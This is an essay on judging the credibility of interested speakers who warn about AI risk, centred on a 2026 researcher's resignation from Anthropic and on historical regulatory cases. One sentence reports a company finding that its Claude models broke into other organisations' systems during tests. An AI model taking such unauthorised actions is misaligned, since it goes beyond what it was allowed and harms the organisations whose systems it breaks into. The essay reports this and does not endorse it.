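When b is 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3, and the government responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An expert who sees a danger of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If he sees 0.2, he wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so he has no reason to exaggerate and says "low".

A third message would not work. The same condition applies at every cut and makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, so three ranges would not fit between 0 and 1. Two messages still reduce the government's average loss from about 0.083 to 0.031. When b reaches 0.25, the cut falls to 0, the expert says "high" whatever he sees, and the government learns nothing.

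The surviving messages differ in precision. "Low" covers a range of 0.3 and "high" a range of 0.7, so a speaker who leans towards alarm gives more precise information when he reassures than when he warns. If he wants as much alarm as possible however small the danger is, he conveys nothing, because he will always choose the word that produces the stronger response. A listener should therefore ask whether the speaker would consider any response excessive. The head of an AI company probably would, since a permanent ban would ruin him, but a campaigner who wants a permanent ban regardless of the danger may not.

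Distrust can also sustain itself. If the government ignores everything the expert says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and the government is then right to ignore him. This can happen even when the expert's bias, b, is tiny.

### Disclosure, sacrifice and opposition

Crawford and Sobel's expert can't prove what he says, but Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, considered speakers who can prove their claims and who may stay silent but can't lie. Suppose every company in an industry has had a safety audit, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and may publish its certificate or hide it. If buyers assume that a silent company is average, at 50, every company above 50 will publish. Buyers then know that the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst stay silent, and buyers can treat silence as a sign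 of a low score.

The argument works only if the listener knows that the speaker has the evidence and the speaker loses little by publishing it. Neither condition reliably holds in AI. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) describes a slide, apparently from Anthropic's presentation to investors, on how efficiently the company trains its models. A line rises from July 2024 to October 2026 against an axis with no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points are based on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee called it routine legal wording.

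A company selling shares wants to look impressive, so by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, investors should suspect that the missing numbers are modest. But the company also has a good reason to withhold even excellent numbers, because they would help competitors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, found the curve alarming and wished he could discuss the absolute figures, but said he would not break his confidentiality agreement. We can't infer anything about the figures from his silence, because the agreement would bind him even if they were unremarkable.

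A speaker who can't prove a claim can sometimes show that he believes it by giving something up. Michael Spence worked out the logic for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and a year of study costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to everyone with a year and a half of study and 1 to everyone else, able workers will study, because they gain 1 in wages at a cost of 0.75. The others won't, because the same study would cost them 1.5. Employers can then identify able workers by their diplomas, even if the courses taught them nothing.

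Resigning to warn the public can cost a sincere researcher and an insincere one the same amount but benefit them differently. Suppose each must give up $1 million in shares to leave. A researcher who believes that the technology may kill his family might value the warning at $3 million. One who doesn't believe it, and expects $500,000 in fees and book sales, would stay. The public can tell them apart only because the $1 million loss falls between those two figures. If they had to give up only $200,000, both would leave.

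Sacrifice is evidence that a speaker believes his warning, but the belief can still be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would begin on 21 May. He was clearly sincere but mistaken. Requiring a sacrifice can deter lies, but even a large one won't prevent honest mistakes. The interested expert in the earlier example warned about 90% of dangerous technologies and 60% of harmless ones. If two-thirds of his false alarms were lies and the rest honest mistakes, a sacrifice that deterred only the lies would reduce the share of harmless technologies he warned about to 20%. His warning would then raise the estimated probability of danger from 10% to 33%, instead of to 14%.

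A listener can also look for a second speaker who wants the opposite outcome. In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), two experts see the same facts and advise in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting the more informative one alone if they lean in the same direction, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions. An extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can then bring out the whole truth. Altman's endorsement of Amodei is therefore worth less to a government than a detailed reply from Zuckerberg or Huang would be. But Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the facts. Huang does not run Anthropic's training, so he can point out weak steps in Amodei's inference but can't correct Amodei's account of what happened inside the company.

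### Statements against interest

American courts use similar reasoning in an exception to their usual ban on hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows such a statement if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was against his own interest when he made it. It must have been so damaging to his money, his property or his legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The committee that drafted the rule assumed that people don't say things that harm themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

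Under the rule, if a statement harms the speaker, the court can infer that the speaker believes it. But the speaker can still be mistaken, so to conclude that the statement is true, the court also needs the speaker to have been in a position to know. In criminal cases, the rule also requires corroboration when the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

The Supreme Court narrowed the hearsay exception for statements against interest in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by a man named Harris, who admitted his own part and said that the drugs belonged to Williamson. The court held that a remark is not credible merely because it is part of a confession that is, as a whole, against the speaker's interest. Although Harris damaged his own interests by admitting guilt, he might have shifted the blame by naming Williamson.

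The same division applies to AI companies' statements. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. That admission exposes the company to lawsuits and embarrassment, which is a reason to believe it. The admission would not make a proposal for new rules published alongside it more credible, because the proposal might help the company.

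### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay. He is a 27-year-old British mathematician who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His thread, quoted at length in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*, made several kinds of claim. He judged that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He also described his colleagues' views, writing that those who build AI sincerely fear it might kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that senior people toned down their language for the press and expressed more fear in private.

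His forecast came later and was more specific. He told the news agency AFP that recursive self-improvement could compress decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He was more reassuring about the present, telling CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. In Crawford and Sobel's model, reassurance is the most informative kind of statement an alarmed speaker can make.

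Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees must stay six before their first shares vest, or become theirs to keep (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills. Ten weeks later the company was on the stock market, and most of his former colleagues had become multimillionaires, according to AFP in Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). How much he would have received is not public. But his sincerity is easier to believe because, if he had wanted only fame, he could have waited two months, taken the shares and then posted the same thread.

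Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. On 9 November the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked him on stage why he had not given them up, since they might weaken his credibility. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." He said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. After days of ridicule, he promised to give everything the shares bring in to AI safety organisations, which he has not named.

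The promise is a weaker signal than the resignation because Coxon has not disclosed how many shares he owns, he made it under public pressure, and it has cost him nothing so far. He also hopes to work for a non-profit, perhaps in AI safety, and might benefit indirectly from donations to that field. The promise would become a costly signal if he sold the shares and published the receipts.

Reich's question also conflated Coxon's possible hypocrisy with his financial incentive. If Coxon persuades governments to restrain OpenAI, his shares will probably lose value, so his warning is a statement against interest for as long as he owns them. If alarm makes OpenAI look more powerful and raises its share price, the shares give him a reason to exaggerate. Owning them may be hypocritical in either case, but that concerns his standing to criticise the company and doesn't establish whether he gains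 or loses financially from the warning.

### Hubinger's support from inside

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic and did not resign, replied about an hour and a half after the thread appeared. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade and said that current models were not an extinction threat. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". News coverage also reported the lack of a plan, as in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

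Hubinger's reply is good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe, because Hubinger is one of those people and works with many of the others. It is weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct, because he and Coxon had access to similar information and worked in the same professional community. Their agreement is closer to that of Krishna and Morgan's two experts with the same bias than to independent confirmation.

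The parts of the reply also differ in whether they serve his interests. Admitting, weeks before a share sale, that the company has no plan for the central problem in his field reflects badly on his employer and his team, while an estimate above 10% makes the team look important. Following *Williamson*, a listener should give more credit to the admission than to the estimate.

Public statements from those who worry most can misrepresent what AI researchers think. If thousands of people at AI companies have privately estimated the danger, those with the highest estimates are the most likely to resign. Sharma mentions that Jon Benton also left Anthropic, shortly before Coxon, and accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger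 regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The gap between his figure and Hubinger's shows how much sincere insiders can differ. A confidential survey of everyone at the companies would be more informative than any number of resignations.

### The doubts about Coxon

Critics raised three doubts about Coxon, beginning with his short time at Anthropic. Erick Erickson's column in Townhall, which he says Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, points out that Coxon had been there for no more than four months. That is correct. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) misleadingly gives him three years "at the lab", but those years cover his whole career in pretraining, most of it at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to GPT-4o. He therefore had ample time to learn how quickly models improve, but much less to learn how Anthropic behaves under pressure.

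Coxon admitted to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and said he feared what the race would lead it to do. This seems inconsistent with "neither company is acting responsibly", unless taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, which seems to be his view. The admission weakened his own case, so there is reason to believe it. Sacks drew a fair conclusion from it. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to Coxon, Sacks argued that Coxon brought no memo, dataset or hidden incident, and that journalists treated a forecast as a disclosure.

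The next doubt is about publicity. The Wall Street Journal published its story on the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, so he or someone acting for him must have briefed the paper, as people with news to announce routinely do. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR Firm* summarises a more damaging report by the technology publication Pirate Wires. Two people familiar with the matter said that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon on media appearances, and Pirate Wires saw an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Yudkowsky. Yet when Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he replied "Not at all".

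Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, emphasizes the contradiction. The email does not show that the firm wrote or planned the thread, and Coxon may have thought Baier was asking whether it had. Otherwise his answer was untrue. Either way, the listener has reason to be more careful with claims that rest on Coxon's word alone, such as his account of what executives say in private. His claim that builders of AI fear extinction has more support, because Hubinger confirmed it under his own name.

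Erickson also cites a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted the thread, 76% of them outside the United States. Nobody can tell whether that is unusual without knowing what share of reposts on X normally comes from abroad, especially since the author is British and the post drew more than 165 million views.

The doubt about money concerns the people who spread the thread. Among the first to repost it were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to Amuse on X, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended 2025 grants of $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for AI Futures. Amuse on X also lists $1.635 million for an "AI Policy Institute" but doesn't explain how that body is related to Wildeford's Network. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic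 and led its first large funding round, according to the company's 2021 announcement. Townhall names another donor, Dustin Moskovitz, as the leader of that round, but the announcement lists him as a participant.

The grants show that the thread spread through a network of advocates who share donors, so a listener shouldn't count their support as several independent opinions. They don't show that anyone paid Coxon to resign. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The closest link to Coxon himself is a 2022 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Erickson doesn't explain what it was for. If it concerned AI risk, Coxon may have been worried before he worked at an AI company, in which case his fear would owe less to what he saw there.

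### Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI

Kokotajlo had made a similar choice two years earlier. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and left in April 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Kevin Roose of The New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million.

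Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees it would not cancel their vested shares. This does not weaken the signal, which depends on what he expected to lose when he refused. His signal was probably clearer than Coxon's, because he risked money he had already earned, and outsiders could roughly estimate the amount. He also risked it for something definite, the freedom to criticise OpenAI, whereas Coxon has said he will keep to his confidentiality agreement.

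Kokotajlo's sacrifice is evidence of what he believed in 2024. He has since built an organisation that publishes forecasts of rapid and dangerous AI progress and depends on donors who take such forecasts seriously, so he is again an interested speaker. The evidence about OpenAI's exit agreements does not depend on his sacrifice or his new interest, because reporters could read the documents themselves and OpenAI changed its terms.

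## What happened when governments acted on, or dismissed, warnings from interested speakers?

Coxon's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are too recent for anyone to know whether they are right. Older warnings have had time to come true or fail, so we can ask what each speaker stood to gain, whether the claim was true, and whether the response served the public.

| Case | Who had a stake | Was the claim true? | Did the response serve the public? |
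|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1986 | DuPont, which could sell dearer substitutes | Yes | Yes |
| Meat inspection, 1891–1906 | Large packers, who wanted to export | Yes | Partly |
| The "missile gap", 1957–61 | The US Air Force and Democratic candidates | No | Mostly not |
| Cigarettes, from 1953 | Tobacco companies, which denied the danger | No, the reassurance was false | No |
| Pandemic influenza, 2009 | Advisers whom drug companies had paid | Yes, but the pandemic was milder than feared | Partly |
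| The Y2K computer fault, 1999 | Consultants and software companies | Yes, but nobody knows how bad it would have been | Probably, at too high a price |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The scientists who did the research | Apparently not | Yes, because the limits were cheap and temporary |

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company went from fighting limits on CFCs to supporting them.

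At first DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years while the industry paid for research. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. But one of its customers, Johnson Wax, dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975. Other brands followed, and the government then restricted most aerosol uses. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, while their European rivals went on selling CFCs for spray cans. The American companies had more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they couldn't raise prices in real terms.

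In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding work on substitutes for CFCs. In 1985 British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced its support for international limits. DuPont said it was responding to the new findings about ozone, according to Peter Montague, who wrote an environmental newsletter.

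DuPont also had a commercial reason to change sides. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of ordinary CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. Few companies had the skill to make the substitutes. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which contradicts the popular story that DuPont changed its position because its patents were running out.

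Independent scientists had made the discoveries about the ozone layer, so governments didn't have to rely on DuPont's word. Governments learnt more from the company about substitutes. The industry was in a position to know how quickly it could develop these, and when it conceded that it could do so within five years, it gave up its best argument against a phase-out.

DuPont had a stake in restricting CFCs but didn't push for the strictest rules possible. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. It also preferred a treaty to stricter American rules that wouldn't bind its foreign competitors. *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's record, quotes its 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". In the Montreal Protocol that September, governments agreed to halve production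 by 2000. Six months later a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Governments accepted DuPont's support without giving it everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without buying a DuPont substitute. The large chemical companies still did well, and Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers in developing countries among the losers. But the ozone layer is recovering, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that most of it would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

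### The packers who wanted inspectors

American meatpackers had a similar reason to welcome regulation. Around 1880 several European governments banned American pork because it could carry trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. The disease was real, although those governments also wanted to protect their own farmers. The large Chicago packers needed a certificate that foreign buyers would trust, and they supported the federal inspection law of 1891. Inspectors then used microscopes to examine pork bound for countries that required the test, but not pork meant for Americans.

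In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in the packing houses, and President Theodore Roosevelt's investigators confirmed much of the description. When Congress considered a stronger law, the packers objected to paying for the inspectors and to printing dates on cans, and Congress gave way on both points. The historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), treats the episode as regulation that the largest firms wanted and helped to shape. Slaughterhouses did become cleaner, but inspectors continued to judge meat mainly by sight, touch and smell, which can't detect most dangerous bacteria, until the government began to require a more scientific system in 1996.

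The packers' interest explains the gaps in the law better than it explains the law. Legislators would have left the public worse off if they had refused to act because Armour and Swift approved of inspection, but they might have got a better law by examining which clauses the packers wanted removed.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, showing that it had rockets powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a national estimate of December 1957 forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, but by February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 launchers. (The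 Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes the figure of 500 to the Air Force.) In September 1961 the agencies put the actual number at 10 to 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), and they later judged even this slightly too high.

The Air Force would get larger budgets if Congress feared Soviet missiles, and its estimates tended to be high. In an earlier estimate published by the Office of the Historian, its intelligence chief expected a figure near the top of the 140–200 range. In September 1961 he still believed there were about 50 launchers and expected 250 by mid-1963, while his colleagues expected 75 to 125 by then. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, often dissented with lower estimates.

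Bias explains the differences between the services but not most of the error. The CIA, which bought no missiles, was also wrong. The lowest figure in the 1960 forecast was more than five times the highest figure in the corrected one. Krishna and Morgan's remedy of consulting experts with opposite biases couldn't work here, because neither the Air Force nor the Army knew the facts. Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's work on national estimates, called the evidence on Soviet production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a briefing note he drafted in February 1961. He wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too serious for them to stay silent.

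Other interested parties made the error worse. Until January 1960, officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared this with how many the United States planned to build. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. He had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and the Arms Control Association finds that the United States was never behind.

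The dispute ended when photographs from the first American spy satellites let analysts look for launch sites themselves. The politicians were slower to adjust. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he only later understood that the Air Force and the CIA had prepared different estimates. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that McNamara's surrender to Kennedy on the missile gap wasted billions of dollars, as he admitted, and made the country less safe. Some of the spending was useful, because missiles in silos and submarines are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but the country did not need to rush to catch up with a Soviet force that barely existed.

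### Tobacco companies and reassurance

Interested speakers also deny dangers. By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and Ernst Wynder and his colleagues had produced tumours in 44% of the mice whose skin they painted with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met to agree on a response, and in January 1954 they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and promised to pay for research through a new committee.

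At least one company had reason to doubt this. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research for his employer and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The government took no serious action for ten years. Cigarette sales per adult fell briefly, then rose to a peak in 1963, the year before the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

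The cigarette makers' early tactics resembled DuPont's. Both industries paid for research and asked the public to wait for the results, and in 1954 a vice-president of Philip Morris said his company would stop business the next day if it knew its product was harmful. DuPont eventually kept a similar promise and Philip Morris did not. Honesty probably explains this less than the fact that DuPont had a profitable substitute ready, while the cigarette makers had nothing comparable to sell. A company's promise to stop selling a harmful product means little if the company also decides when the evidence of harm is strong enough.

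### Two influenza warnings

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Hansen and Tickner describe what followed in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts told President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country before the next winter. Two congressmen suspected that the plan would mainly enrich vaccine manufacturers. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but officials decided that distribution would then take too long.

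British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms, but the programme went ahead. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed the disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

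Ford's advisers were wrong about the virus, but Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously unreasonable, because scientists then had grounds to expect a pandemic that could kill millions. I think the proposal to store the vaccine deserved serious consideration, since the government could have prepared for the same danger without exposing anyone to the side effects until the danger was nearer.

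In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another new influenza virus. A year later, in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), published in the medical journal BMJ, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that made them, including Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu. WHO had not published these ties, and it had kept secret the names of most of the committee that advised it during the pandemic.

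The warning was right about the virus's spread around the world but too pessimistic about its severity. A 2012 study led by Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year, within Hansen and Tickner's range of 250,000 to 500,000 for ordinary annual epidemics. However, most victims in 2009 were under 65, while ordinary influenza mostly kills the old.

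An independent panel under Harvey Fineberg, co-author of a well-known study of the 1976 programme, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. The remedies varied in value. Vaccines protected people but arrived late in many countries, and one caused narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in a small number of children. Britain spent more than £400 million on stockpiles of Tamiflu. When Cochrane reviewers obtained the full trial reports in 2014, they found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, with no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The conflict of interest was most relevant to the choice of drug, because the evidence that the virus was spreading did not depend on a company's unpublished data.

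### The Y2K repairs

Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Consultants and software companies that sold repairs warned of failures in banks, power stations and hospitals. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government agencies would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

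That is what we would expect if the repairs had worked, and also if most of them had been unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small businesses that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. This is evidence of overspending, but it isn't decisive, because those that did little often depended less on old computers and could buy software that others had already paid to fix.

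The millennium bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome before staff found the error in May 2000. Engineers could check a consultant's warning by copying a system, setting its clock forward and seeing whether it failed. Leaders of large organisations could have asked for the results of such tests to decide which repairs were worth buying.

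### Scientists who restricted themselves

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria with new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or with DNA from animal viruses, might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Nobody had proof that this would happen, but researchers generally complied.

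The scientists had conflicting interests. The pause delayed work that could make their careers, and competitors might have ignored it. But the scientists also hoped that acting early would keep politicians from writing the rules. Two of the eleven, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the basic method, and in November 1974 Stanford University applied for a patent on it that eventually earned over $200 million. A lasting ban would have made the patent much less valuable, so their support for the letter went against their financial interest.

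About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Researchers would do the riskier work in sealed laboratories with bacteria too weak to survive outside, and would not do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on these ideas. Its scientists then tested one of the fears by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the guidelines from 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the mid-1980s.

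The original fear now looks exaggerated, since nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of experiment. But the restrictions did little harm because they were narrow and officials loosened them as evidence arrived. Boyer's company, Genentech, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Critics of Asilomar object less to the limits than to who set them. The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, on which the public might have wanted a say.

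### Can anyone count the false alarms?

Critics of precautionary regulation say that governments often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how often this is true. They collected 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment by searching the literature and interviewing experts.

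To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The researchers checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then against national reviews if there were none, and then against individual studies. Hansen and Tickner published the full list in 2013. Adding up their verdicts gives these totals:

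| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 influenza programme |

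The other three false alarms were American warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people; the slow approval of food irradiation; and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. The destruction of the ozone layer is also on the list because one book had called it a false alarm, but the researchers classed it as a real risk.

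Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the review but criticised its criteria. He argued that the researchers labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Some of their classifications support his criticism. They counted monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally safe. The two later authors concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

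That confidence depends heavily on the 32 uncertain cases. If later research cleared all of them and regulators had acted in each, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The definition also leaves out harm that arises without regulation. Many British parents refused the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because of a false claim linking it to autism, but the review doesn't count this as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

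Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their review can't establish this, because they started with accusations of overregulation and didn't count the warnings governments received. Similarly, a hospital that upholds 4 of 88 complaints hasn't shown that it treated 95% of its patients well, because it would also need to know how many patients it had and how many were harmed but never complained.

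The same defect is worse in the seven cases in this section, because people remember them for their dramatic endings or use them to make a point. Hardly anyone remembers a warning that a government ignored without harm, or a danger that an engineer quietly removed. The cases therefore can't show how often interested speakers warn when there is no danger, which is the figure missing from the earlier arithmetic. But they can refute general rules. The ozone case disproves the claim that a warning must be false if a company profits from it, and the missile gap disproves the claim that officials with access to secret information can be trusted to get it right.

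Historical cases are also a poor guide to the largest dangers. Most people survived each of the harms described here, and if a warning of human extinction came true, no historians would be left to record it.

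## Do AI companies gain from the alarm they raise?

DuPont's gain from limits on CFCs was easy to estimate, because the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Nobody has published a comparable figure for what an AI company gains by warning people about its own product. Critics have suggested that such warnings lead to rules that hold back competitors, advertise the product's power, and distract from the harm AI already does.

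People who accuse AI companies of gaining from alarm usually also want to show that the companies raise it for profit or that the alarm is false. A dentist earns money from every filling, but that doesn't show that she diagnosed a cavity in order to earn it, and even if she did, the tooth may be decayed. We can check her price list to see whether she gains, but to learn her reasons, we would want to know what she recommends when honest advice costs her money. To find out whether the tooth is decayed, we would need an X-ray. Similarly, the lobbying and sales records of AI companies can provide some evidence about their gains and their reasons, but we would still need to test the models to find out whether the warnings are true.

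### Rules that hold back competitors

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. Governments can give an industry subsidies, keep new firms out of its market, restrict substitutes for its product and fix its prices. Industries also organise more easily than the public does. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and brings ten companies $50 million each. Every company will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, and no customer will spend a day fighting it to save $5. Erickson's Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new long-distance carrier.

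In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules can be popular. He named his theory "bootleggers and Baptists" after two groups that benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave the bans a respectable justification, so the bootleggers never had to argue for them in public. The theory applies whether or not alcohol is harmful.

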